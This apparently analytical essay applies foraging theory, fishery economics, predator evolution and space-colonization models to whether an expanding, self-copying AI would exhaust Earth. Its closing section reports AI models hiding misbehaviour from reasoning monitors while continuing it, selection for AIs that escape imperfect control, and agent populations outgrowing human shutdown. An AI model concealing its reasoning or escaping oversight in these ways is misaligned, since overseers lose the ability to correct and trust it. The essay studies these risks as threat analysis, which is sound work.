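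The colony began leasing areas for oyster farming in 1884. A long-term stake gave the leaseholders a reason to invest in their beds and look after them, but they didn't know what would harm the oysters there. They bought cheap oysters from New Zealand to fatten on the beds, and if Ogburn and colleagues are right about mudworm, those oysters brought the parasite that destroyed the remaining reefs.

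People may also protect a place because they value it, though this is hard to separate from having a stake in it. *Ecological Meltdown in the Firth of Clyde, Scotland* (Thurstan and Roberts, 2010) describes a large sea inlet near Glasgow that was closed to big trawlers in 1889, after local fishers and scientists called for protection. The ban held until 1962, when the authorities allowed trawling for Norway lobster in the outer waters. They lifted the remaining restrictions near the shore in 1984, under pressure from the fishing industry. By the early 2000s, catches of cod, haddock and other bottom-living fish had fallen almost to nothing.

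## When does a resource user leave something behind?

A thrush may leave a bush that still has berries because it can eat faster at a fresh one. Fishing crews often give up on a stock before they have caught the last fish, because those fish may cost more to catch than they would sell for. Neither has to care about what remains. Some parasites and predators have also evolved to take less than they could. An AI that can copy itself differs from all of these users because one copy can keep using the old site while another moves to a new one.

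### Moving on to a fresh patch

Ecologists call a separate clump of food, such as a bush or a pond, a *patch*. A baboon picking maize kernels out of the dirt finds them more and more slowly, and at some point it should walk to another patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when. According to his *marginal value theorem*, a forager that wants as much food per hour as possible should leave when its intake rate falls to its average over the whole cycle of travelling and feeding. If it stayed longer, it would feed at a below-average rate.

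Suppose that after *t* hours in a patch, a forager has eaten a share 1 − e^(−*t*) of the food. It eats 63% in the first hour and only another 23% in the second. Its rate of intake at time *t* is e^(−*t*). If each journey between patches takes τ hours, its average rate is (1 − e^(−*t*))/(*t* + τ). The two rates are equal when

e^*t* = 1 + *t* + τ.

| Travel time τ, in hours | Best time to spend in the patch | Share of the food left behind |
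|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 hours | 66% |
| 1 | 1.15 hours | 32% |
| 10 | 2.61 hours | 7% |

A forager takes only the easiest food from a patch when another is close by, and clears the patch more thoroughly when the next one is far away. Trips to the asteroids take months or years, so the marginal value theorem implies that even an AI that meant to leave Earth would do best to exploit it quite thoroughly first.

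The *giving-up density* is the amount of food per unit of area that remains when a forager quits. The ecologist Joel Brown measured it in the 1980s by mixing seeds into trays of sand, letting desert rodents forage in them, and counting the leftover seeds. Brown reasoned that an animal should quit when its harvest no longer makes up for the energy it burns, the danger from predators, and the value of whatever else it could be doing. Desert rodents often leave more seeds in trays out in the open than in trays under bushes, where owls have more trouble reaching the rodents.

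Charnov's theorem does not explicitly model where resources lie, as Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil point out in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*. A starting habitat is therefore just another patch in the theorem, although a real one may have a halo of depleted resources around it, as a seabird colony does.

The theorem also assumes that a forager can be in only one place. The thrush abandons the last berries because staying for them keeps it from a fuller bush. An agent that can copy itself can keep one copy at work and send another ahead. Suppose the copy that stays needs the equivalent of 1% of the patch's original contents per hour to keep running. It is worth running until its intake falls to that rate, which happens after about 4.6 hours in total, with 1% of the food remaining. Travel time no longer affects how much remains.

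Building the copy also uses resources. In the first row of the table, the original forager leaves 66% of the patch, and a copy could collect almost all of that while using about 4% for upkeep. Making the copy would yield a net gain if building it took less than roughly 61% of a patch. In the last row, only 7% remains, so building the copy would have to take less than about 4%.

While an AI has few machines, each might be more useful in the asteroid belt than on Earth. But the more machines it has, the less it gives up by sending one back, so this is a reason for the AI to use Earth later, but not to spare it.

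Brown's other two costs still apply to an agent that can copy itself. Machines that were expensive to run on Earth, or that people kept destroying, might stop early and stay away. The expense or danger of taking the remaining resources would then protect them, and the attractions of space would matter little.

### When it pays to take everything

Unlike a forager in Charnov's theorem, someone who owns a fishery or a forest sees it recover, and can leave part of it in place as an investment. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark concluded that this might not be enough to save the blue whale, even if a single company owned all the whales and cared only about profit. Whales breed so slowly that the company could earn more by killing them and investing the money elsewhere.

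Suppose a forest grows 3% a year, so that timber worth 100 today will be worth 103 next year if the owner leaves it standing. If the owner instead fells the trees and invests the proceeds in capital that doubles every year, they will have 200. After ten years, the forest would be worth 134 and the invested proceeds 102,400. The owner would do best to *liquidate* the forest, meaning to use up a renewable resource completely because the proceeds grow faster elsewhere. Waiting would be more profitable only if the price of timber rose by about 94% a year.

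Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give the general condition for the most profitable stock, which they call a "modified golden rule":

*F*′(*x*) − *c*′(*x*)*F*(*x*) / (*p* − *c*(*x*)) = δ.

- *x* is the size of the stock and *F*(*x*) is its natural growth per year. *F*′(*x*) is the extra growth that one more unit of stock brings, which makes it the stock's own rate of interest.
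- *p* is the price of a harvested unit, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of harvesting it. That cost rises as the stock shrinks, so *c*′(*x*) is negative and the whole second term adds to the left-hand side. This term is the *marginal stock effect*: what a larger stock saves each year in harvesting costs, relative to the profit from taking one more unit now.
- δ is the discount rate, here the return that the owner can earn on other investments.

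The left-hand side is therefore the return on leaving one more tree standing, and the right-hand side is the return on felling it. The owner lets the stock grow when the left side is larger, and fells every tree if the right side is larger even for the last one.

With logistic growth, the stock's own rate of interest cannot exceed *r*, its growth rate when scarce. If harvesting costs nothing, the owner keeps a stock of (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*), and keeps none once the discount rate δ reaches *r*. The table compares this with a case in which the cost of harvesting a unit is inversely proportional to the stock, and harvesting stops being profitable when the stock falls to 10% of *K*.

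| Resource and its growth rate *r* | Return elsewhere, δ | Stock kept if harvesting is free | Stock kept if harvesting stops paying at 10% of *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, 30% a year | 5% | 42% of *K* | 48% of *K* |
| Forest, 3% | 2% | 17% | 32% |
| Forest, 3% | 5% | None | 18% |
| Forest, 3% | 69%, which doubles capital every year | None | 10% |

In the last row, the forest's growth makes almost no difference. The owner leaves the trees that cost too much to reach and cuts down the rest.

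Where harvesting is expensive, the remainder can be large. *Maximum economic yield*, by Grafton, Kompas and colleagues, examines when the most profitable stock of fish exceeds the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch, including when the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. In the model used for the table, if fishing becomes unprofitable when the stock falls to 40% of *K*, the owner keeps the stock at half of *K* even when δ is twice *r*.

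### The cost of the last units

Economists have disagreed about how far this protection goes. Vernon Smith had argued that harvesting a species to extinction could be optimal if the species grew slowly enough. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, traced this result to Smith's assumption that halving both the number of fish and the number of fishers halves the catch, so each fisher catches as much as before. Under that assumption, a small enough crew can make money from any stock, however tiny. Sinn objected that the ocean stays the same size as fish numbers fall, so the remaining fish are more spread out and each fisher catches less. At some point the catch is worth less than the fisher could earn in another job.

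Sinn's version of the model gives the size of the remnant. Let a worker's catch be *Q*^β, where *Q* is the stock and β measures how strongly the catch depends on it. If a fish sells for *v* and the worker could earn *y* elsewhere, fishing stops at the latest when the stock falls to

*Q* = (*y*/*v*)^(1/β).

A low growth rate does not reduce this remnant. Sinn concluded that even a very slow-growing species need not die out, but that it still could in two situations. Some animals gather in herds or shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, and a boat that finds a shoal may fill its nets even on the last catch. A species may also need a minimum number of individuals to survive. If fishing remains profitable below that number, the species disappears even though catching the last few isn't worthwhile.

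Cropper shows in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that when a species has a minimum viable population, harvesting the whole stock can be the most profitable plan at any discount rate, even for a patient owner, if the initial stock is small enough. An earlier paper, *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979), assumed a more complex relationship between the size of a harvest and its benefits than Clark had. It found that extinction was optimal when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only for small initial stocks.

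High prices can also undo the protection. Collectors pay more for rare animals, and *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct* (Holden and McDonald-Madden, 2017) revisits the idea that this can make the last individuals worth hunting despite the longer search. People also kill rare species while pursuing common ones. A trawler crew fishing for a common species will keep any valuable rare fish that turns up in the net, and income from the common fish covers the cost of the search.

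An agent that can copy itself is more likely to liquidate a resource, because its capital may grow very fast, which raises δ, and its labour may become very cheap. Sinn's formula implies that cutting the cost of labour to a tenth cuts the remnant to a tenth if a worker's catch is proportional to the stock, and to a hundredth if the catch is proportional to the square root of the stock.

Fast growth tends to leave more behind for a while. In Clark and colleagues' model, the yearly cost of using a machine includes the return that the money tied up in it could have earned elsewhere. A machine worth 100 that loses 10% of its value each year costs 13 a year when capital earns 3%, and 79 when capital doubles yearly. An AI that could earn such high returns elsewhere might not use its machines to harvest the last trees. Once growth elsewhere slowed, as the light cage implies it must, the machines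 would become cheaper to use on Earth and the remnant would shrink.

Slower growth would also lower δ, which would reduce the reward for liquidating resources that still regrow. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* considers a planner whose discount rate declines over time. The planner runs the stock down early, when the rate is high, and intends to let it recover later. That plan might work for a forest with some seed trees left, but it would not bring back an extinct species, and the planner might change its mind when the time came to let the stock recover.

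Clark and colleagues show that once an owner has paid for equipment that has no other use and can't be resold or moved, only the running costs matter, so the owner may harvest a stock to a lower level than it would have before the purchase. Mines and power plants built into the ground on Earth would be equipment of this kind.

All these calculations also assume that the owner wants what the resource produces. An AI with no use for timber would ignore the forest's 3% growth and compare the trees only with whatever else it could put on the same ground.

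### Restraint that evolves

Predators might reach a similar result to Clark's owner without calculating. In the 1960s the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin suggested that predators evolve to be *prudent*, catching enough prey to sustain themselves without ruining their food supply. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that a greedy predator living among prudent ones eats what they leave and has more young. Prudence could therefore spread only if groups of prudent predators outlasted groups of greedy ones, which Maynard Smith and Slatkin thought unlikely.

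In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the idea with the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it. They grew the two in a large network of small, separate populations and varied only the pattern of migration between them. Two kinds of virus evolved. The "rapacious" kind outcompeted the "prudent" kind when they shared bacteria, but the prudent kind produced more virus when it had the bacteria to itself. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was restricted to short distances, and rapacious viruses took over when migrants could go anywhere.

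*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of work on how harmful parasites become to their hosts, gives the usual explanation. A very harmful parasite that can't travel far quickly uses up the hosts around it and is left among infected ones, while a milder parasite still has healthy hosts nearby. Easy travel removes this disadvantage, because the harmful parasite can reach fresh hosts before it runs out of them locally. *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations* finds a similar effect in a model of migrating animals, where the parasite becomes more harmful when migration is less of a burden on infected hosts. At least one model of space colonization applies the same reasoning to civilizations.

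*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* describes an exception to this rule. The experiment used a different virus and put so many virus particles into each small population that several usually infected the same cell. Under those conditions, fast-killing strains competed better inside a shared cell, although they spread less well to new cells. Isolation between patches therefore gives less protection when rivals are already competing within a patch.

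Some predatory mites show restraint by leaving before their prey runs out. The mite *Phytoseiulus persimilis* eats spider mites on leaves and drifts to new leaves on the wind. Some lines, called Killers, leave only after eating all the prey. Others, called Milkers, begin leaving earlier, so fewer predators stay to feed and the prey lasts longer. In *Artificial selection for timing of dispersal in predatory mites*, Revynthi, Verkleij and colleagues (2022) bred mites for early or late departure over six rounds in small wind tunnels. As theory predicted, the early leavers and their prey coexisted for longer, and more predators in total set out for new leaves.

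Here, spreading outward did relieve the place where the spread began. But the researchers measured this by how long the prey lasted, and they followed each leaf for only about 20 days, until the prey or predators had gone. Theory also predicts that the Milker strategy survives only where predator populations are well isolated, because otherwise Killers arrive and eat what the Milkers left.

*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) proposes how predators that eat many kinds of prey could evolve prudence. A greedy predator can wipe out its best prey and survive on other species. But this poorer diet makes it more likely to lose out to a competitor, or to succumb to a disease that a better-fed population would have survived. Greedy predators invade new places easily but do not last as long there as prudent ones.

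In their computer model, species kept invading a patch representing one of many similar patches, and newly arrived predators inherited their attack rate, with some mutation, from predators already in the system. The researchers tried starting attack rates that differed by a factor of 100. The rates always settled at a level where a newly arrived predator would, without competition, leave about 17 descendants in the full model, or 7 in a simplified one. This counts as prudence because the model set no ceiling on attack rates.

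However, the result depends on mutation. About 80% of mutations in the model made predators less effective, and without that bias, attack rates would have climbed until every predator died out.

Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg looked for the same pattern in four invasions:

| Invader | During the boom | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Comb jelly in the Black Sea | Anchovy declined sharply after an outbreak in 1989 | Fell about fivefold in three years, and again after a predator arrived in 1997 |
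| Lionfish on reefs in the Bahamas | Grew by about 71% a year | Fell by up to 99% in four years on some reefs |
| Signal crayfish in 44 Swedish lakes | Grew rapidly in most lakes | 41% of those populations collapsed, after 10.8 years on average |
| Argentine ants at 150 sites in New Zealand | Other ants became scarcer | 40% of populations disappeared, typically after 10 to 18 years |

The cases fit the theory loosely. The crayfish collapses happened in Swedish lakes, but the evidence that crayfish deplete their prey comes from Finland. Predators or disease, rather than overexploitation of prey, might explain part of the fall in comb jellies and lionfish. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg say that only a careful meta-analysis could establish how common the pattern is, and that their evidence for different steps of the process comes from different systems. Nobody has yet observed the whole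 process produce more prudent predators in the wild.

In the table, anchovy catches and other ants recovered once the invaders declined. But selection for prudence works through the failure of greedy populations, which damage their habitats first. It requires many habitats and many rounds of failure, and an AI starting out on Earth would not have been through any.

Copying might remove one obstacle to restraint. Exact copies with the same goal have no reason to compete for resources, so they could agree to leave something without worrying that another copy would take it. They would still need a reason to leave it. For a single AI with obedient copies, the decision would again depend on Clark's comparison of growth rates, unless the AI values Earth for its own sake.

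### Roving bandits

The economist Mancur Olson distinguished a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, from a stationary bandit, who stays to rule it. The stationary bandit leaves the villagers enough to keep producing because he plans to take a share next year too. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies the idea to fishing and warns that exploitation can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond.

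Their main American example is the green sea urchin in Maine. According to excerpts in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), urchins multiplied in the mid-1980s after the fish that ate them disappeared. An unregulated harvest for Japanese sushi markets began in 1987, and the stock was soon badly depleted. The marine scientist Bob Steneck, quoted in UMaine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, said almost all of the state's 1,500 urchin harvesters had gone out of business. He described Maine as "just a small island in the way"; the same Asian demand had been depleting stocks along other coasts in turn.

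The buyers were rovers, since they could turn to another coast when Maine's stock ran out, but Maine's harvesters mostly were not. The state later gave harvesters a part in managing the fishery, but that failed to save it. Maine's lobster fishery, which Steneck praises for its conservation ethic, suggests that local control can work, though lobster fishers had far longer to develop their rules.

Under Clark's rule, roving matters even when the rovers are patient, because a boat that will never return gains nothing from growth or cheaper fishing next year. Both terms on the left-hand side therefore drop out, and the boat fishes until the catch no longer covers its costs. For the fish in the earlier table, an owner would keep 48% of *K*, while roving boats would leave 10%.

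An AI in sole control of Earth and the asteroids would be an owner, since nobody else could take what it left. Several competing AIs would be closer to roving bandits, because each would expect a rival to take anything it spared. But Olson's stationary bandit spares the villagers because he lives on what they produce. An AI that stayed would lack that motive if its machines did all its work.

### Conditions for protecting an origin

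| Mechanism | It protects the starting habitat if |
|---|---|
| Moving on to a better patch | The agent cannot cheaply leave a copy behind, and does not come back when the better patches fill up |
| Returns from regrowth | The agent wants what the habitat produces, the stock grows faster than its other investments, and nobody else can take it |
| High cost of the last units | Taking them stays expensive as technology improves, and the remnant is large enough to survive |
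| Evolved prudence | Greedy populations have repeatedly ruined their own habitats and died out, and could not easily escape to new ones |

Of these, only the difficulty of getting the last units of a resource could hold back a fast-growing AI that had no use for living things, and whether it did would depend on the resource. The last scattered fish in an ocean are hard to find, but clearing the last hectare of a plain for solar panels takes about as much effort as clearing the first.

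## What do models of space colonization predict for the home world?

Most models of space colonization are attempts to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers see no sign of aliens although a single spreading civilization could have filled the galaxy long ago. The models deal more with how far and fast colonists travel than with the planet they came from. They are also untested, since nobody has watched a civilization spread between stars. But any model of when colonists move on and what they use up first has implications for the home world.

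### A race for unclaimed stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled how colonists would behave after a very long race. In his model, small craft called seeds land at a star, build up an industry and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached, so whoever lands first keeps it. Colonists differ in their preferences and pass them on, so the fastest movers come to dominate the front, as they did among the cane toads.

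Let *R* be the resources a colony has built up when it launches, *C* the cost of one seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The average number of seeds that reach the next star is then

*G* = *R* / (*CA*).

If *G* is below one at the front, the colonists die out. If it is above one, some of them can give up part of the surplus to launch earlier or aim farther, and their descendants pull ahead and become the new front. So *G* is exactly one at a stable front. Even if a colony launches a million seeds, on average only one survives to found another colony.

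The same reasoning shows when colonists should launch. Suppose half of the remaining seeds fail in each light-year of flight, so that every doubling of a colony's capital lets it reach one light-year further. A colony starts with capital worth one seed and spends five years setting up. Its capital then doubles every year for 20 years. After that, the best resources run out and each doubling takes two years.

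| Years at the star before launch | Doublings | Distance one seed survives, in light-years | Years at the star per light-year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 35 | 25 | 25 | 1.4 |

The fastest colonists launch in year 25, just as growth slows. Hanson proves a more general version of this result for seeds that fail at a constant rate per unit of distance, and finds the same for the steady wave that forms far from the origin. The colonists leave when their growth rate falls to its average since they landed, which resembles Charnov's rule for foragers.

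Hanson infers that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had slowed. Even with empty stars available, they would stay because time spent growing at home makes them faster later. This counts against the hope that an AI would soon depart and leave the solar system to us. But the model treats the whole solar system as one site, so it doesn't show when an AI would move its industry from Earth to the asteroids. It also assumes fixed technology, and it applies to the founders only if they already have the preferences that the race will later favour.

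### Resources too slow to use

Another of Hanson's results is more encouraging for a home world. Colonists in a race ignore resources that would make their capital grow too slowly. In the example above, the cutoff is 0.8 doublings a year, so they would leave behind a deposit that took two years to double their capital. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

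Earth would benefit from being hard to use, and most of its mass probably is, since it lies beneath thousands of kilometres of rock. But living things depend on the sunlit surface, which is the easiest part to use. Hanson expects a colony to use the best resources it can reach before poorer ones, and an AI built on Earth would have to begin with Earth's.

The model also leaves some stars untouched, because seeds have trouble finding the last free ones. Hanson suggests that a wave of aliens might have passed our region long ago and missed the Sun. The origin of a wave can't be missed this way, because the colonists are already there.

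Slower colonists might later use what the fast ones left behind. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the speed of the first, would cover less than half as much volume, so his predictions might still hold across most of the colonized region. But the slower wave would reach the area around its origin first, including the home world.

In Hanson's later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, colonists who fall behind the front keep trying to catch up, since luck might carry them back to it. They accept poorer stars, stay longer and send out more seeds at lower speeds, but they still avoid growing very slowly. If everyone behaved like this, most sites far behind the front would end up abandoned, with their best resources gone.

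This would change completely if a few colonists gave up the race. Selection only weakly disfavors colonies that leave a little capital behind, and Hanson thinks some probably would. The colonists who stayed could develop their own star and then resettle the empty ones nearby. They could hold these stars because defending an established colony takes far fewer resources than sending an invasion between stars. They would then use the slow resources after all. The same difficulty arises for Charnov's forager if it can copy itself.

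### Gathering nearby resources first

Colonists in a hurry have another reason to use resources close to home. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. The stronger group has 80% of the resources of a solar system and launches at once at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. If the weaker group also launched at once, it would reach only 55% of the speed of light and take about 360 years. Instead, it spreads to nearby stars, uses their resources to launch much faster probes, and arrives after 214 years.

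The detour works because the volume of space the weaker group can harvest grows with the cube of time. Gathering for less than seven years would bring in too little to win, and gathering for more than 40 would give the stronger group too long a lead. The stronger group loses only because it fails to gather resources first, which it could also have done. Sandberg concludes that harvesting nearby first makes sense even without a rival, if the destination is far enough away.

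Sandberg's example begins after the two groups have divided up the solar system, so they may already have consumed Earth. They would not need to, because Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. Giving up that much mass would delay the stronger group's probes by roughly an hour and a half on a journey of 240 years. But this applies only to an expander that can already turn the Sun's mass into fuel. For an AI whose industry is still on Earth, the nearby resources are Earth's.

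### How much speed is worth

In Hanson's model, colonists burn nearly everything for speed because those who don't will fall behind. But a civilization with other aims could race just as hard and turn to those aims once the front had moved out of reach. The extra instructions its seeds would need to carry would weigh almost nothing compared with the engines, shielding and factories. If they slowed each seed by one part in a trillion, the seeds would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

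Even that handicap would eventually decide the race in an endless universe. But the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away, and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable, so the race would probably end before such small differences mattered. The reward for burning resources also shrinks as the unclaimed galaxies run out, and nobody has a reason to burn the last of their resources.

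Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion from physics. If a civilization makes a share *f* of its resources into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses, the probes travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. With half the resources in probes, they reach 87% of light speed. With a tenth in probes, they reach 99.5%. Further spending on energy gains very little, and collisions with dust and gas eventually make higher speeds too dangerous. Sandberg finds that reaching top speed takes only a very small part of the resources within reach. The main exceptions are voyages so dangerous that nearly every probe fails, and races between rivals already at the speed limit, where each extra probe is another lottery ticket.

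Sandberg also points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. Probes that fly directly to other galaxies would go through few generations. In earlier work, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong proposed powering such launches with a Dyson swarm, a large set of orbiting solar collectors, built by dismantling Mercury.

Selection needs inherited differences as well as generations, and engineers may be able to prevent such differences. Wiley compares copying probes to cell division. Sending one probe to every star in the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through roughly 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Designers could also make probes check their instructions and not run faulty copies. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar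 System*, adds that designers could limit the number of generations, in the way that many animal cells stop dividing after a certain number of divisions.

An AI that wanted to spare Earth could therefore probably do so without losing a race to expand. Its distant copies could share its attitude toward Earth, whether that is a wish to spare it or indifference.

### Parasites and mutualists

In Hanson's race, colonists don't suffer from damage to a place they have left. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (Starling and Forgan, 2018) starts from the opposite case, in which a civilization lives on its planet as a parasite or a partner lives on a host. In the standard equation for virulence, a parasite's success is the rate at which it reaches new hosts divided by the rate at which infections end. Infections end when the host recovers, dies of the parasite or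 dies of something else. A harmful parasite therefore gains if it spreads faster but loses if its hosts die sooner.

Starling and Forgan simulated a galaxy of stars, planets and evolving life. They gave each civilization a fixed virulence score from −1, for an extreme mutualist that benefits its planet, to +1, for an extreme parasite. The chance that a young civilization destroys itself is 1/[R(1 − v)], capped at 100%, where R is the planet's recovery rate and v is the civilization's virulence score. If the recovery rate is 4, the chance is 12.5% for an extreme mutualist, 25% for a neutral civilization and 100% for any civilization with a score of 0.75 or more.

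The survivors may settle other planets in their own system. Their chance of doing so is proportional to one plus the score, so parasites have an advantage here. The chance is lower when the planets are further apart or more massive, because massive planets are harder to leave. It also falls as the sum of the recovery rate and the score rises.

When civilizations could not travel between stars, the simulation produced about five times as many extreme mutualists as extreme parasites. Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. The most extreme mutualists have a score of −1, and one plus that score is zero, so they never settle a second planet. They outnumber the extreme parasites because the simulation assumes that they seldom destroy themselves.

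Starling and Forgan then let parasites, but not mutualists, travel to other stars and take over planets where life had not yet become intelligent. The most virulent parasites travelled fastest.

| Maximum speed, as a share of light speed | In km per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 | The peak number of parasites roughly doubles |
| 0.0001 | 30 | Parasites are the most common type |
| 0.001 | 300 | Parasites dominate, and the peak number of mutualists falls to a third |

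Parasites take over at roughly the speed of existing spacecraft such as Voyager 1, which travels at about 17 km per second. Starling and Forgan doubted that colony ships carrying their own fuel could go much faster than 30 km per second, and concluded that mutualism is probably the norm in the galaxy. Sandberg's probes would travel thousands of times faster, which would reverse that conclusion.

This is weak evidence in either direction, because only parasites could travel in the model, so mutualists could hardly win. Starling and Forgan acknowledge that their results depend heavily on assumptions, and that the critical speed depends on how many civilizations there are. The mechanism is plausible, since Kerr's viruses also evolved to be more rapacious when they could migrate easily. But the mechanism protects a host only if the parasite needs the host alive. People need Earth's soil, air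 and water. An AI whose factories could run without them might ruin the biosphere without suffering the penalty that holds parasites back in this model, even if it could never reach another star.

### Whether fast growth defeats itself

A civilization that damages its home might collapse before it spreads far. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposed this as a reason we see no aliens. As in McInnes's light cage argument, fast-growing civilizations must either slow down or collapse. Slow-growing ones may be common but would not have filled the galaxy yet. They cite Easter Island as a likely case of collapse, though many researchers now doubt that its population crashed before Europeans arrived. Their example of a slow-growing society is the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert.

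If this is right, the civilizations that last are mostly those that learned to live within their limits. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that these limits may lie beyond a single planet, so a civilization might safely grow exponentially until it had settled its whole solar system. An AI that learned restraint only at that stage could already have used up Earth.

Critics doubt that collapse would stop an expansion. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* objects that the explanation has to hold for every civilization, in every colony, at all times. It calls the assumption of such uniform behaviour the "monocultural fallacy". Colonies at different stars would be too far apart to share an economy, so the collapse of one need not bring down the others. Even if each colony launched only one ship every 10,000 years, and the ships travelled at about the speed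 of existing probes, the colonies would fill the galaxy within a billion years.

Wiley adds that fast-growing societies took over most of Earth while the !Kung did not. Ellery considers the sustainability argument irrelevant to self-replicating probes because a probe needs only a small part of a planetary system's resources to copy itself. Its spread therefore does not depend on the system's carrying capacity. Probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail.

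These objections are convincing about the expansion, but they don't show that the home world would be safe. If colonies are independent, they can prosper even if the home world collapses. Ellery's probes would do little damage to the systems they visited, but only because their purpose is to explore. In the same paper, Ellery warns that a superintelligent AI able to act in the physical world could compete with people for resources.

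A civilization that never spreads could also endanger its home world. Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that advanced civilizations would give up the biological urge to fill every niche and focus on using resources efficiently. They would resemble city-states more than empires. Yet the typical city-state he describes uses all the energy of its own planetary system and may bring home more resources from nearby stars. If it took all the Sun's light and returned none to Earth, photosynthesis would stop.

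### What changes for a single coordinated expander

Several of these results depend on rivals competing over many generations. A single AI, or a set of copies that all follow the same plan, might not have rivals or go through many generations.

| Result | Does it need rivals? | Does it need many generations? |
|---|---|---|
| Colonists wait until growth at home slows | Not if the expander wants speed for its own reasons | Not in that case |
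| Slow-growing resources stay unused | Yes, or some other reason to hurry | Yes, if selection is what makes colonists hurry |
| Nearby resources come first | No | No |
| Parasites outnumber mutualists once travel is fast | It needs many civilizations | No, because colonies found no further colonies |
| Fast growth ends in collapse | No | It needs enough growth to reach a limit |

Most of the results that still hold for a single expander favour using nearby resources early. An AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies soon would have good reason to build up its industry around the Sun first, even without rivals. The result that might have led an AI to spare part of Earth applies only if the AI is in a hurry. Without rivals, it could keep some copies at home for as long as it liked to use the resources that are slow to exploit.

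An AI without rivals would also have more freedom to spare Earth, because nobody would overtake it if it did. The objection about monocultures is weaker for an AI too. Human colonies would diverge because messages between stars take years, but exact copies of an AI could follow the same policy without exchanging messages.

Selection at the front would come too late to decide what happens to Earth. It changes colonists over many generations, whereas the AI that first built up industry on Earth would belong to the founding generation and still have its original goals. Hanson argues that the race can be prevented while industry around the Sun is still growing quickly, because anyone who leaves early against the wishes of those at home risks being overrun by richer and more advanced pursuers. Once growth slows, the pursuers lose that advantage. One AI might therefore keep control through the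 years when its industry was growing fastest and Earth's resources were most useful to it.

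## Is Earth a native range or new ground for an AI?

An AI would expand from the place where it originated, as a species expands from its native range. But the other inhabitants of a native range can withstand the species because they have a long history with it, and nothing on Earth has a long history with AI. In that respect, Earth would be new ground for an AI, as Michigan was for the emerald ash borer, an insect its trees had no long history with.

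AI also differs from any wild species because people have to build it, power it and repair the machines it runs on, whereas the ash borer could live in Michigan without human help.

### Human control as a natural enemy

The closest thing an AI has to a natural enemy is a person who can shut it down or refuse to run more copies. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. Breeders decide which AIs reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem, AIs spread in an open environment and nobody directs the selection. For ecosystems, the paper predicts cheating, parasitism and deception, which selfish copying has produced even in very simple digital systems.

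Breeders could also lose control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help an AI escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in a mathematical model. Penalties produce real compliance only if they are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour, but not so strong that hiding it works better than complying. They cite an experiment in which developers penalized AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

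Wasps put similar pressure on the ash borer to evolve defenses, but Asian ash forests have survived, partly because wasps and trees can evolve too. Human institutions can adapt faster than wasps, but they could protect Earth only if they improve as fast as AIs find ways around them.

People might also be able to control a few AIs but not many. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of AI agents that grows when it adds members faster than people shut them down. If agents work alone, the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows. If they pool their discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often, so the group can have a critical size below which it shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported in 1932 that goldfish in water containing toxic silver lived longer in a group than alone.

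In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, a group of 16 agents shrinks, but a group of more than about 460 grows. They chose these numbers to show the effect, and the model doesn't establish that any current AI is near such a threshold. But it does imply that a safety test on a few agents is weak evidence about how thousands would behave.

### Whether the residents could resist

People developed their defences, such as laws, locks, passwords and a suspicion of strangers who ask for money, against other people. These defences may work against an AI that behaves like a human criminal but fail against one that finds a new method.

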